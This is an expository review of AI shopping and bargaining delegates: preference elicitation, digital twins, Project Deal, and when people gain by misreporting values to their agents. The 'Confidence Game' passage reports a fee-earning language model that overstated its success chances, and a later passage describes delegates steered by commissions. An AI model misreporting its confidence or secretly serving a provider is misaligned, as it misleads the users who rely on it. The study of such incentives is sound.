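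Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reduce the conversation to a single message in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*. Business school students who want combinations of courses fill in the school's usual form and add a paragraph about what they like. For each student, a language model then answers about 300 questions about which of two schedules the student would prefer. These answers train a separate model of how much the student values different schedules.

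The language model chose the right schedule about 72% of the time, or 60% if it didn't reason step by step first. Even so, the students' final schedules were worth 19.3% more to them than those based on the form alone. An existing method that asks the students themselves 20 such questions improved schedules by 14.2%. Many poor answers can be as useful as a few good ones because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. The researchers also used a training method designed to tolerate wrong answers.

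Their own figures suggest that the language model's mistakes are not fully independent. When they replaced the model with random answers that were right 70% of the time, the improvement was 26.5%. The real model was slightly more accurate but achieved a smaller improvement. The difference is close to the margin of error, but it has a plausible explanation. If a student forgets to mention that they hate early classes, the model may get every question about early classes wrong, and asking more such questions won't help.

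The improvement also depends on how many mistakes students make on the form. When the simulated students made about half as many, the improvement fell to 4%, which was not statistically significant. Every course had unlimited places, so the students never competed for one. The questions compare schedules without mentioning money, so the answers show which schedules a student prefers, but not how much the student would pay for them. A delegate that needs a price would have to include one in the comparison, for example by asking whether the principal would prefer the bicycle for $55 or no bicycle.

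In both experiments, language models played the people and the researchers assumed honest answers. The experiments therefore don't show how accurately a delegate would learn a real person's price, or what happens when that person could gain by misleading it. Lahaie and Parkes also didn't address incentives in their 2004 work.

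## How accurately language models learn what a person wants

Most of the experiments on delegates designed to ask fewer questions used language models to play the principals. Fewer studies have involved real people, and of those, some let delegates trade on people's behalf while others compare a model's predictions with people's own answers. A delegate needs to know the most its principal would actually pay or the least they would actually accept, and these studies give only indirect evidence of how well it can learn that.

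### A week of trading between delegates

The most realistic test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which the company ran on its own staff in December 2025. Its model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they might sell or buy and at what prices. Each employee's answers became the instructions for a Claude delegate with $100 to spend. The delegates advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

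Employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings hovered around 4. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, though that figure is probably too high because the question was hypothetical.

None of this shows that the delegates had learned anyone's limits. Suppose an owner would take as little as $30 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $80. Both might call $45 or $60 fair, and a delegate could agree on either price without knowing either limit. If a delegate sets its principal's ceiling too low and misses a purchase, there is no deal to rate. An average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Anthropic did not use BDM or any other incentive-compatible procedure to measure what the goods were worth to people, so there is nothing to check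 the limits the delegates set against.

One delegate bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modelled his preferences so accurately. But a second snowboard is usually worth much less than the first, so the delegate may have learned his taste and still badly misjudged how much he would pay. Another delegate advertised for a bicycle of any kind at "up to $100", the whole budget Anthropic had given each participant. It agreed to pay $65 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. If the bike was worth $50 to the principal, the deal lost them $15, and the record of the sale would not show the loss.

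The company ran three more copies of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the most capable. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The same seller's broken bike went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling.

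The employees with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of its deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

Each person's instructions were the same in every market, so the price gap reflects how the models used those instructions, not how well the interview captured people's limits. But the gap does show that satisfaction is a poor way to judge a delegate. If people don't notice losing $2 or $3 on a $12 item, they probably won't notice that their delegate has their limit wrong by the same amount.

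Employees who asked for tough bargaining when selling earned about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for tough bargaining didn't pay less. The price a seller gave the delegate therefore seems to have mattered more than the tone they asked for, although some of those sellers may have had better things to sell.

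### Some people write better instructions

Imas, Lee and Misra studied instructions more closely in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). They asked people to write a "strategic playbook" for AI agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 of surplus. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting. Their bonuses grew with the surplus their agents won.

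Everyone had the same goal, so differences in taste couldn't explain differences in results. Yet the results varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly, and depended on who had written the instructions. The writers' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about them. A numerical summary of the instructions' text explained 63%. Switching to a better model made little difference.

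Imas and colleagues call the ability to make an agent pursue one's objective "machine fluency". A buyer who lacks it might know that a bicycle is worth $60 to them and still write, "Aim for about $45 but be reasonable." The delegate then has to guess whether $55 is reasonable. The experiment can't show how often delegates get the limit wrong in this way, because the researchers supplied the limits. It tests how well people turn a known limit into instructions.

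These results conflict with Project Deal, where the choice of model mattered and requests for tough bargaining did not. One likely reason is that Anthropic tested only how aggressive the instructions were, while the 63% figure reflects the whole text. Project Deal's interviews may be another reason, because Claude asked each employee about the same topics, which would make up for some people's lack of skill at writing instructions. If so, an interview is safer than an empty text box for a principal with little machine fluency, but neither experiment compared the two.

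### Approving each move

A principal who doubts that a delegate has understood them could ask to approve every step. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared this with full delegation. They put 243 people in groups of three to trade coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. Each person played three games, with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in each:

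- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on a move the player had already planned.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players could also ignore the help and act for themselves on any turn.

In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain from trade. Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 62%, compared with 56% for the coach and 54% for the adviser. The evidence for the delegate's advantage is only suggestive, because its p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.10 after correcting for the three kinds of help tested. When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the adviser and only 19% picked the delegate.

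Players changed about 30% of the offers the adviser recommended. Zhu and colleagues think these changes filtered out large, lopsided trades that would have benefited both sides. But the researchers had assigned the chips' values, so the AI had no personal tastes to learn, and a player's change could not correct a mistake about them. A principal buying a real bicycle who blocks an offer of $55 may be revealing a limit of $50 that the delegate did not know. The experiment therefore probably understates how useful approval would be when the delegate is unsure of the limit.

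### Predicting a person from past answers

A delegate that already knows a lot about its principal might be able to predict their answers without asking. A *digital twin* is a language model that uses one person's data to answer as that person would. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of 2,058 US adults, who had each spent almost two and a half hours answering about 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. The researchers held back each person's answers to 88 of the questions and had GPT-4.1-mini predict them from that person's other answers. The participants answered those 88 questions again roughly two to four weeks after first answering them.

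A yes-or-no prediction scored 100% if it matched the person's first answer and 0% if it didn't. For a numerical answer,

accuracy = 1 − (size of the error / range of possible answers)

The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, while people's second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 81.7%. Toubia and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and report that the twins reached 88% of human consistency. That ratio is flattering because random guessing scores 59.2%. The twins closed 56% of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency.

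In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the same research group (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this came from information specific to the individual. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They then compared the twins with a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age and income, and a model given no information about the person.

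| Source of the answer | Toubia and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, weeks later | 81.7% | not reported |
| Twin with the person's past answers | 71.7% | 74.8% |
| Model with demographic facts only | not reported | 74.6% |
| Model with no personal information | not reported | 73.4% |
| Random guessing | 59.2% | 62.9% |

The two columns cover different questions, so only figures within the same column are comparable. In the later study, the twins beat random guessing by 11.9 percentage points. A model with no personal information beat it by 10.5 points using general knowledge of how people answer, so hundreds of personal answers added only 1.4 points. If the models were equally accurate at guessing prices between $0 and $100, the twin would be off by about $25 on average, and a model that knew nothing about the buyer by about $27.

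Personal data helped more with telling people apart. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's own averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic model and 0.08 for the model with no personal information. Even 0.20 is weak, since it means the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Correlation also measures only how well a model ranks people, so a model can do well on it and still get their answers wrong. If one buyer would pay $40 for a bicycle and another $80, twins that estimate $80 and $120 rank the two correctly but would let both overpay by up to $40.

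Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the person it was imitating. This is a serious fault in a simulated survey, which should reproduce the range of opinion, but it is less clearly a fault in a delegate, because an estimate based on weak evidence should stay close to the average. With a correlation of 0.2, the most accurate estimates would vary only a fifth as much as people's answers.

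But a cautious estimate works badly for an unusual principal. If people with a similar profile would pay about $60 for a bicycle, a keen cyclist who would pay $300 may get an estimate of $70. The delegate would then miss most of the bicycles the cyclist wants, so it should ask the cyclist before relying on such a weak estimate. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and less accurate for people with strong political views.

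The twins also tended to know more and reason better than the people they imitated. When Toubia's team asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins answered correctly, and an anchoring number that swayed the people had no effect on the twins. These differences make the twins less accurate imitations, but they don't necessarily make them worse delegates, because a buyer who is easily swayed by a high opening price may be better off with an agent that isn't.

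### Right about the average, wrong about the person

The held-back questions included a pricing survey in which people said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a randomly chosen price. Their average demand curve, which shows what share of people would buy at each price, was practically identical when they took the survey again. The twins' curve also fell as prices rose, but it was inaccurate when the products were free. Similarly, *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how six models weigh money against a user's inconvenience, and most tended to reject or undervalue a reward that involved no inconvenience. A delegate that did the same might turn down a free bicycle lock.

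A demand curve can be right even if every individual prediction is wrong, as long as the errors cancel out. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, September 2026) used the Twin-2K-500 data to separate accuracy about groups from accuracy about individuals. One of its 12 comparisons came from a question that asked some people for a buying price and others for a selling price. Sellers' prices exceeded buyers' by 1.68 standard deviations among the people and 1.35 among the digital twins, so the twins reproduced the gap fairly well.

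The researchers then looked within each group to see whether sellers who asked for more than other sellers had twins that did the same. The correlation was 0.07, which means the twins explained about half of one per cent of the remaining variation (the square of the correlation). The twins reproduced the general tendency of sellers to ask for more, but gave almost no information about which sellers asked for the most. A delegate that already had the average selling price would gain almost nothing by consulting such a twin.

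The median correlation across the comparisons was even lower, at 0.028. Wang and colleagues then asked whether twins could replace the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of the people it needed. This would require a squared correlation above 0.10, or a correlation above about 0.32. The highest they found was 0.26, so even the best twins could not have made up the shortfall.

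When people answer the same questions again, the demand curve barely changes, and their second answers predict their first with 81.7% accuracy. A delegate that knew how a person usually answers could predict the first answer more accurately than that, because both of the person's answers reflect some momentary carelessness or mood.

Newer models have so far improved more at reproducing average effects than at predicting individual answers. Peng's team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the older GPT-4.1 gave the best results overall. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the Twin-2K-500 tasks with six other models and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known average effects, while the others reproduced five to seven. But most correlations with individual answers were below 0.30, and in about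 half the tasks they were no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues also tried political questions and gave the model each person's party, which should have made prediction easier. The average correlation was 0.19 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.22 with the much newer GPT-5.4. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But even a more capable model can't predict a preference that its data doesn't reflect, so better questions may help a delegate more than a better model.

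### Twins built from product reviews

Personality questionnaires may be the wrong data for predicting purchases. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (Xuan, Hwang and Lee, 2026) instead used people's online writing. It gave GPT-5.1 twins of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors access to up to 1,000 of each person's own posts and comments. The test used 163 posts in which someone compared two options, such as two kinds of screen, and said which they preferred. The twin had to predict that preference using only what the person had written earlier.

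The paper reports an accuracy of 87.73%, but it also lists 149 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, which would be 91%. Both figures are far above the 50% expected by chance and much more impressive than the correlations in the questionnaire studies.

The test was also easier. People who post a comparison of two screens probably have strong opinions about screens, and may have expressed the same opinion before. Xuan and colleagues don't report how often a model with no personal data would have guessed correctly. In the questionnaire studies, such a model did nearly as well as the twins. But knowing what most enthusiasts prefer can't explain every success. One user thought 4K screens were overrated and preferred a lower resolution, and the twin predicted this correctly.

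The researchers describe their test as based on revealed preference, but the reviewers only said which option they preferred, so these are stated preferences. Each twin then chose one monitor from each of 16 pairs, and a conjoint analysis of the choices found that the type of screen panel mattered most. The researchers did not ask the 200 people whether they would have made the same choices. The method may help a delegate decide which monitors to look at, but price was not one of the features, so a delegate couldn't convert the results into dollars or set a limit on what to pay.

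### No test against real payments

No study published in 2026 appears to have compared a model's estimates of what individuals would pay with an incentive-compatible measure of what the same people would pay. *PRISM-X* (2026), which involved both real and simulated users, came close. It used BDM rules to ask people how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to various AI models, and the average bid was $2.96. Nobody paid, because the researchers couldn't supply the subscriptions, and they told participants this afterwards. People who believed the rules when they bid still had a reason to answer honestly.

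Other studies test models against different kinds of data. *LLM-SAA* (2026) has models estimate how willingness to pay for chocolate varies across a group of consumers in the Philippines, but not what any one of them would pay. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) simulates individuals, using 522 people's answers about what they would choose to pay for art and music. Because these are survey answers, a model that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce any hypothetical bias.

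The estimates may also depend on how the question is worded. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, describing the view in more positive terms doubled the value implied by Gemini 3.1 Pro's hotel choices and quadrupled the value implied by GPT-4o's. A study that tried only one wording could therefore make a model look much better or worse at estimating prices than it is.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A delegate would interview people about some ordinary goods and estimate the most each person would pay for each item. The researchers would then train the same people in the BDM rules, sell them the goods under those rules, and compare their bids with the delegate's estimates. They would also compare the bids with the group's average bid, since a model can look accurate just by predicting what most people would pay. Finally, they would compare the bids with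 the price each person names when asked directly. If the delegate's estimates were wrong by $12 on average and people's own stated prices by $9, asking people directly would be more accurate than using the delegate's estimates.

The experiment should also record what each error would cost the principal at the prices on offer, because an estimate can be $10 off without changing any purchase.

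## When it pays to mislead one's own delegate

A delegate that interpreted every answer correctly would still learn the wrong price if the principal gave a false one. The principal has a reason to do this whenever a false price would lead the delegate to a better deal than the true price would.

### A delegate that buys at the first low price

Amazon's shopping assistant includes about the simplest delegate possible. The user sets a target price for an item, and Amazon says the assistant buys it automatically when the price drops to that level. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* adds that the assistant checks the price every 30 minutes, keeps a request open for up to six months and gives the user 24 hours to cancel an order.

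Suppose a buyer values a bicycle at $60 and has a delegate like this for two days, Monday and Tuesday. Each day's price is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the two prices are independent. Tuesday is the last chance to buy, so the buyer should enter the true $60 that day. This is worth $18 to the buyer on average, as in the BDM example with the same range of prices.

Buying on Monday means giving up that $18, so the buyer should buy then only if the bicycle leaves them more than $18 better off, which means a price below $60 − $18 = $42. If the delegate buys at the first price below the number the buyer enters, the best number to enter on Monday is $42.

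A buyer who honestly enters $60 on both days gains $25.20 on average, which is $1.62 less than the $26.82 gained by entering $42 and then $60. If the buyer has to enter the same number for both days, the best choice is about $49, which gains $1.07 more than $60. Honesty costs the buyer more when there are more days. With seven days of such prices, the best number for the first day is about $19, and entering $60 throughout costs about $13.

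Shop prices don't usually vary this much, and a buyer who can cancel within 24 hours can undo some hasty purchases. But a buyer has a reason to understate the most they would pay whenever a better offer may come along and the delegate ignores that possibility.

A better delegate would ask for the buyer's value and deadline, then work out the $42 itself. The buyer should tell this delegate the truth. If they reported $42, it would hold out for about $33 on Monday and refuse to pay more than $42 on Tuesday, which would cost them $1.47 on average.

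### What a false report can gain

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives a general condition for when honesty is best. Let *v* be the principal's true value, *r* the value they report, and *a*(*r*) the action the delegate takes after hearing *r*. Let *U*(*a*, *v*) be the principal's expected gain from an action. The most the principal can gain by misreporting is then

(highest *U*(*a*(*r*), *v*) over all reports *r*) − *U*(*a*(*v*), *v*)

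Some actions are out of reach because no report would lead the delegate to take them. The *within-range regret* compares the delegate's response to an honest report with the best action that is within reach:

(highest *U*(*a*, *v*) over all reachable actions *a*) − *U*(*a*(*v*), *v*)

Dube's theorem is that these two quantities are always equal. The reachable actions are exactly those that some report leads to, so choosing the best report is the same as choosing the best reachable action. Subtracting the gain that an honest report brings then gives the same result in both cases.

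A delegate is *loyal* if its within-range regret is zero. Given a truthful report, it takes the best action that any report could have produced, so the principal has no reason to misreport. The two-day price trigger has a within-range regret of $1.62 for a buyer who can change the number each day, while the delegate that works out the $42 itself has none.

The identity is close to a restatement, and Dube claims only that it generalises and renames a known result about auctions. It is still useful because it replaces a question about what a principal might do with one about how the delegate behaves, which a tester can answer without studying principals.

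A delegate can have zero within-range regret and still serve its user badly. One that never buys anything has none, because no report can improve on an honest one. Dube therefore separates within-range regret from ordinary regret, which compares the delegate's action with every possible action, including those that no report would lead it to take. In 60,000 randomly generated games, within-range regret was smaller than ordinary regret 58% of the time, and averaged 1.17 compared with 1.64. Amazon's assistant shows the difference, because its automatic buying works only for items that Amazon itself ships, according to Techlicious. If another shop sells the same headphones for $10 less, no number the user enters will make the assistant buy them there.

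### Why the type of auction doesn't settle the matter

A second-price auction rewards an honest bid, but the delegate turns the principal's report into a bid, so the two can differ. Suppose the buyer with the $60 value faces a single rival bid, equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100.

Suppose a buyer values an item at $60, the delegate bids exactly the figure the buyer reports, and a bid of *b* dollars wins with probability *b*/100. In a second-price auction, the buyer does best by reporting $60, which gains $18 on average. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, reporting $60 gains nothing. A winning bid of *b* leaves the buyer with 60 − *b*, so the expected gain is (60 − *b*)*b*/100, which is highest at $30, where it equals $9.

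Now suppose the delegate always bids half of the value the buyer reports. This is the best bid in the first-price auction, so the buyer can honestly report $60. In the second-price auction, an honest report of $60 produces a bid of only $30, so the buyer has to report $120 to get the best bid of $60.

| Delegate's habit | Best report, second-price auction | Best report, first-price auction |
|---|---|---|
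| Bids the reported value | $60 (honest) | $30 (honesty costs $9) |
| Bids half the reported value | $120 (honesty costs $4.50) | $60 (honest) |

A principal who knows only that a sale uses a second-price rule therefore can't tell whether to be honest with the delegate.

### Delegates that learn by bidding

The usual advice can also reverse when delegates learn how to bid from experience. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two bidders who each report a value to a learning agent. The agents then bid against each other thousands of times for identical items. They are *regret-minimizing*, meaning that over time they do about as well on average as if they had always used the best single bid. The main algorithm keeps a weight for every possible bid up to the reported value and increases the weights of bids that would have done well.

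In a second-price auction, suppose one bidder tells its agent that the item is worth $100 and the other says $50. The first agent soon learns to bid above $50 and wins almost every time. The second agent then earns nothing no matter what it bids, so it has no reason to learn to bid its full $50. Its bids stay spread between $0 and $50, and because they set the price, the winner pays only about $27 on average.

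A bidder whose true value is $40 faces a rival who has reported $50. If the bidder honestly reports $40, their agent almost always loses. If they report $100, the agent almost always wins and pays about $27, so the bidder gains about $13 an item. Exaggerating more increases the gain, because the agent then makes fewer low bids that would teach the rival's agent to bid higher.

Extreme exaggeration can backfire when the rival's report is high. If the rival had reported $90, the losing bids of the rival's agent would average at least $45, and the bidder with the $40 value would lose money on a typical purchase. Kolumbus and Nisan find that extreme exaggeration is the best reply only when the rival's report is below a limit somewhat less than twice the exaggerator's true value.

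In a first-price auction, the winner's agent does have a reason to lower its bids. If it bids too low, the other agent can win at a profit and learns to bid higher. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the bids of two such agents settle into a stable pattern, the bidder with the higher reported value wins and pays about the lower reported value. For the bidders, this works like a second-price auction, so each should report honestly.

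These results depend on how the agents learn. Kolumbus and Nisan contrast them with earlier work in which all the agents first bid at random for a long time. The random bidding gives the weaker agent enough experience to learn to bid its full value, so the second-price auction works as intended. The effect also needs a long series of similar sales, so it matters more for advertising space than for a used bicycle.

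A person can gain by misleading an agent even when it responds as well as possible to its rivals, because the agent's behaviour influences what the rivals do. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan illustrate this with two firms that make the same product. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs to make, which is the least it would accept for one, and the agents learn how much to produce. The market price falls as their total output rises.

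Suppose two firms each have an agent that decides how much to produce. The price is $100 minus the total number of units, and each unit costs $50 to make. With honest reports, each firm earns about $278. If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only $37.50, the agent produces more than it would have at the true cost. The rival's agent responds by producing less, and the misreporting firm's profit rises to $312.50. But if both firms misreport, each choosing its best report given the other's, both claim a cost of $40. They then produce so much that each earns only $200, less than if both had been honest.

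The false cost works like a threat that the agent is certain to carry out. Kolumbus and Nisan prove more generally that a player with one clearly best move can gain by misreporting if they would do better by committing to a different move before the other player chooses. Dube treats the auction results as an example of the identity. This requires a delegate's "action" to mean its whole way of bidding, including the effect on what other delegates learn. A principal can't confirm that a delegate is loyal in this sense by checking that each bid was sensible at the time.

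### Advertisers and their autobidders

Online advertisers often give an autobidder a budget or a *target cost per acquisition*, the most they will pay on average for each sale or other result. The autobidder then bids for many advertising slots at once. In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) found that advertisers can sometimes do better by misreporting these limits, in both first-price and second-price auctions.

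In one of their examples, two advertisers compete for four slots in second-price auctions. The first has a budget of $20 and the second has $49, and each wants to win as much value as it can afford.

| Slot | Value to the first advertiser | Value to the second advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.10 | $1 |
| B | $40 | $20 |
| C | $30 | $25 |
| D | $20 | $100 |

If both advertisers report honestly, the bidding can settle with the first advertiser winning slots A and B, worth $42.10, for $19.11. If the first advertiser instead reports a budget of only $10, it wins A, B and C, worth $72.10, for $10.

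The smaller budget helps because each autobidder's losing bids set the price the other pays. In the second case, the first advertiser's autobidder bids the full value of every slot, so C and D together would cost the rival $50, a dollar more than its budget, and the rival gives up C. An honest report of $20 allows both this better result and the worse one. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that after the $10 report, only the better result is stable.

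They also found exceptions. Honest reports are best in first-price auctions if each autobidder has to bid the same fraction of value on every slot, although an advertiser might then gain by splitting its campaign. The incentive to misreport is also weaker when advertisers agree closely about which slots are valuable and so compete intensely for all of them.

Whether an advertiser gains by misreporting can depend on how it compares uncertain results. Alimohammadi and colleagues count honesty as best only if its worst stable result is at least as good as the best result of any false report. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, argue that this is too strict. A cautious advertiser would compare the worst results of both reports, and an optimistic one would compare the best. They prove that in second-price auctions, neither kind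 of advertiser can gain by reporting a cost target below the true one.

Liaw and Zhu's result is reassuring for cost targets, but it doesn't cover budgets. In the four-slot example, even a cautious advertiser should report $10, because the worst outcome is better than if it reports $20. An advertiser therefore needs to know whether the autobidder uses a cost target or a budget before deciding whether to report it honestly.

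### A spending cap that rewards exaggeration

A rule meant to make a delegate careful can also make it act against its principal's interests. Dube's main example is a first-price auction against one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $300. The item is worth $200 to the principal, so the best bid is $100. A delegate that understands the auction bids half the value the principal reports.

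Now suppose someone adds a spending cap that leaves the first $40 of each bid unchanged and reduces the rest to 40% of its amount. The delegate's $100 bid becomes $40 + 0.4 × $60 = $64. For the final bid to be $100, the delegate has to choose a bid of $190 before the cap applies, so the principal has to report a value of $380.

| Reported value | Cap in place? | Final bid | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
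| $200 | no | $100 | $33.33 |
| $200 | yes | $64 | $29.01 |
| $380 | yes | $100 | $33.33 |
| $380 | no | $190 | $6.33 |

Under the cap, an honest report costs the principal $4.32 compared with exaggerating, which is the delegate's within-range regret. But if the provider removes the cap without telling the principal, the exaggerated report costs them $27 (last row), more than six times what it gained under the cap.

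With a strict cap that never allows a bid above $40, the principal's expected gain would be only $21.33, but no false report could raise it. Dube proves that the same trade-off arises whenever there is a single best bid and a cap moves the honest report's bid away from it. Either some false report can still produce the best bid, so honesty isn't optimal, or no report can produce it.

Dube tested the gradual cap on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Dube instructed each model to maximise the client's expected surplus but didn't mention the cap. Dube then gave each model 25 reported values from $50 to $650, applied the cap to its bids, and looked for the best report for clients with true values from $100 to $300. On every model, the best report was on average between 1.22 and 1.76 times the true value. For a client with a true value of $200, the best report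 among those tested was usually $375.

Seventeen of the models bid half the reported value every time, so their results were identical. Once a model bids this way, the gain from exaggerating follows from arithmetic. The experiment therefore shows that current models can find the right bid in a simple auction, and that a cap they don't know about then makes that bid wrong. It doesn't show how often real delegates have such caps, because Dube designed this one. It also doesn't show people choosing to exaggerate, because a program tried every report on the list.

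In a second test, Dube gave five of the models a menu of four permitted bids and asked each to choose the best, instead of altering the bid afterwards. Four chose correctly when the report was honest, so their clients had nothing to gain by exaggerating, but GPT-4o bid too high. Telling the models the formula for the cap worked less well. Two adjusted almost perfectly, but three overcorrected and did worse for an honest client than when they knew nothing about the cap. A provider that wants honest reports should therefore let the delegate choose among permitted actions and check that it chooses well.

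### Whose interests the delegate serves

The delegates discussed so far try to help their principals, but some may also serve someone else. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe "shadow principals", such as model providers, platforms and advertisers, whose goals can influence an agent without its user noticing. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that conversational agents currently have no fiduciary duty, or legal duty to put their users' interests first, so an agent could favour an advertiser without telling the user.

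A conflict of this kind can give the principal a reason to understate the most they would pay. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $60 for a bicycle, and two shops offer the same model at $52 and $58. The delegate's provider earns a commission from the more expensive shop, so the delegate buys at the highest price the buyer will accept. If the buyer reports the $60 limit honestly, they pay $58 and gain $2. If they claim a limit of $55, they pay $52 and gain $8, so the within-range regret is $6.

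If the delegate instead considers only the shop that pays commission, its within-range regret is zero. The buyer can have the $58 bicycle or none, and no false report will get them the $52 one. By Dube's definition this delegate is loyal, although most people would say it had cheated its principal. Testing a delegate for a conflict of interest therefore requires checking which offers it ignored, as well as whether its principal has an incentive to lie.

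*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer has a conflict of interest when it controls features that affect users and also profits from keeping those users engaged. The paper treats this conflict as a breach of loyalty even if nobody is harmed. Correcting one bad output doesn't remove the conflict, because the developer will make its next decision under the same pressure. The paper's remedies include independent review of how developers train and evaluate their systems. For a shopping delegate, such a review seems a better safeguard than expecting principals to work out which false price would cancel the effect of a commission they may not know about.

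### When the delegate overstates its own chances

A delegate can also mislead its principal about how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a buyer can get a bicycle at the listed price or pay a delegate $3 to try to haggle $10 off. Hiring the delegate is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 30%. Half the time the chance is 80% and half the time it is 20%, and only the delegate can tell which. If it is honest, the buyer hires it only when the chance is 80% and gains $2.50 on average. If it always claims the chance is 80%, the buyer's best response is to hire it every time, for an average gain of $2. The buyer loses the 50 cents even if they know the delegate exaggerates, because its report no longer distinguishes the two cases.

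In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tested a language model that earned a fee whenever a user gave it a task, whether or not it succeeded. They told the model its true chance of success, so a misstatement couldn't be an honest mistake about its ability. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail.

In their theory, honesty tends to break down because a user who believed the agent was always honest would blame any failure on bad luck. The agent could then exaggerate without damaging its reputation, so it would have no reason to stay honest.

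The same thing happened with real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the researchers simply asked how confident it was, and by 19 points when it had a fee to earn. Its confidence also became less informative, with the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers falling from 28.5 points to 13.9.

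Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's misreporting when it knew its true chances would eliminate 68% of what a trusting user could gain by delegating. A user who understood how the model exaggerated could recover less than a third of that loss. The user was a mathematical rule rather than a person, so the percentages depend on the fees and odds the researchers chose. The direction of the result still matters for anyone setting a price, because a buyer can sometimes offset a known spending cap by reporting a higher value but can't recover information the delegate has withheld by reporting a false price.

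### Whether ordinary users would find the better report

Even when a profitable false report exists, people may not find it. Dube acknowledges that whether such a report is easy to find is a separate question. Kolumbus and Nisan say that to exploit the learning agents in the auction examples, users need to understand how both their own agent and the other agents behave. Few people have that knowledge, and only about one subject in six gave the right price for the two-dollar card, even though the best answer was the truth.

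*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) offers some evidence on how well people brief AI agents. People could delegate to an agent that followed their written instructions or to one that had learned from their choices. About three-quarters communicated their preferences at least as well through their choices as through written instructions, and 82% delegated to the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who delegated to the agent with written instructions believed on average that it did better, when it did worse. If people make this mistake when briefing an agent honestly, they are unlikely to work out the best way to mislead it.

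The objection is much weaker for a price trigger. Amazon asks for a target price rather than the most the user would pay, so entering a low number doesn't feel like lying. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that the company is extending the price history it shows to a full year, which helps users guess how low the price might go. People also seem to sense which way to adjust a price, as the students did when they thought their answers would set the cost of a parking pass.

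A buyer who misreports in the right direction can still lose by going too far. In the two-day bicycle example with a single number, a buyer who enters $49 instead of the honest $60 gains $1.07, but one who enters $20 loses $7.20 because the delegate misses too many good prices. Any number below about $38 is worse than the honest one. A buyer who can't estimate future prices should therefore understate only a little, if at all.

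Not everyone has to work out for themselves how to mislead a delegate. An advertiser that buys thousands of slots can test different budgets and keep the one that works best, and people can copy advice they read online. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested a thirty-token request that users can add to their prompts (a token is a word or part of one). It stopped all twelve language models tested from favouring sponsored products, except where the sponsored product was harmful. The request is an instruction rather than a false price, but it shows how little effort a countermeasure can take once someone has published it.

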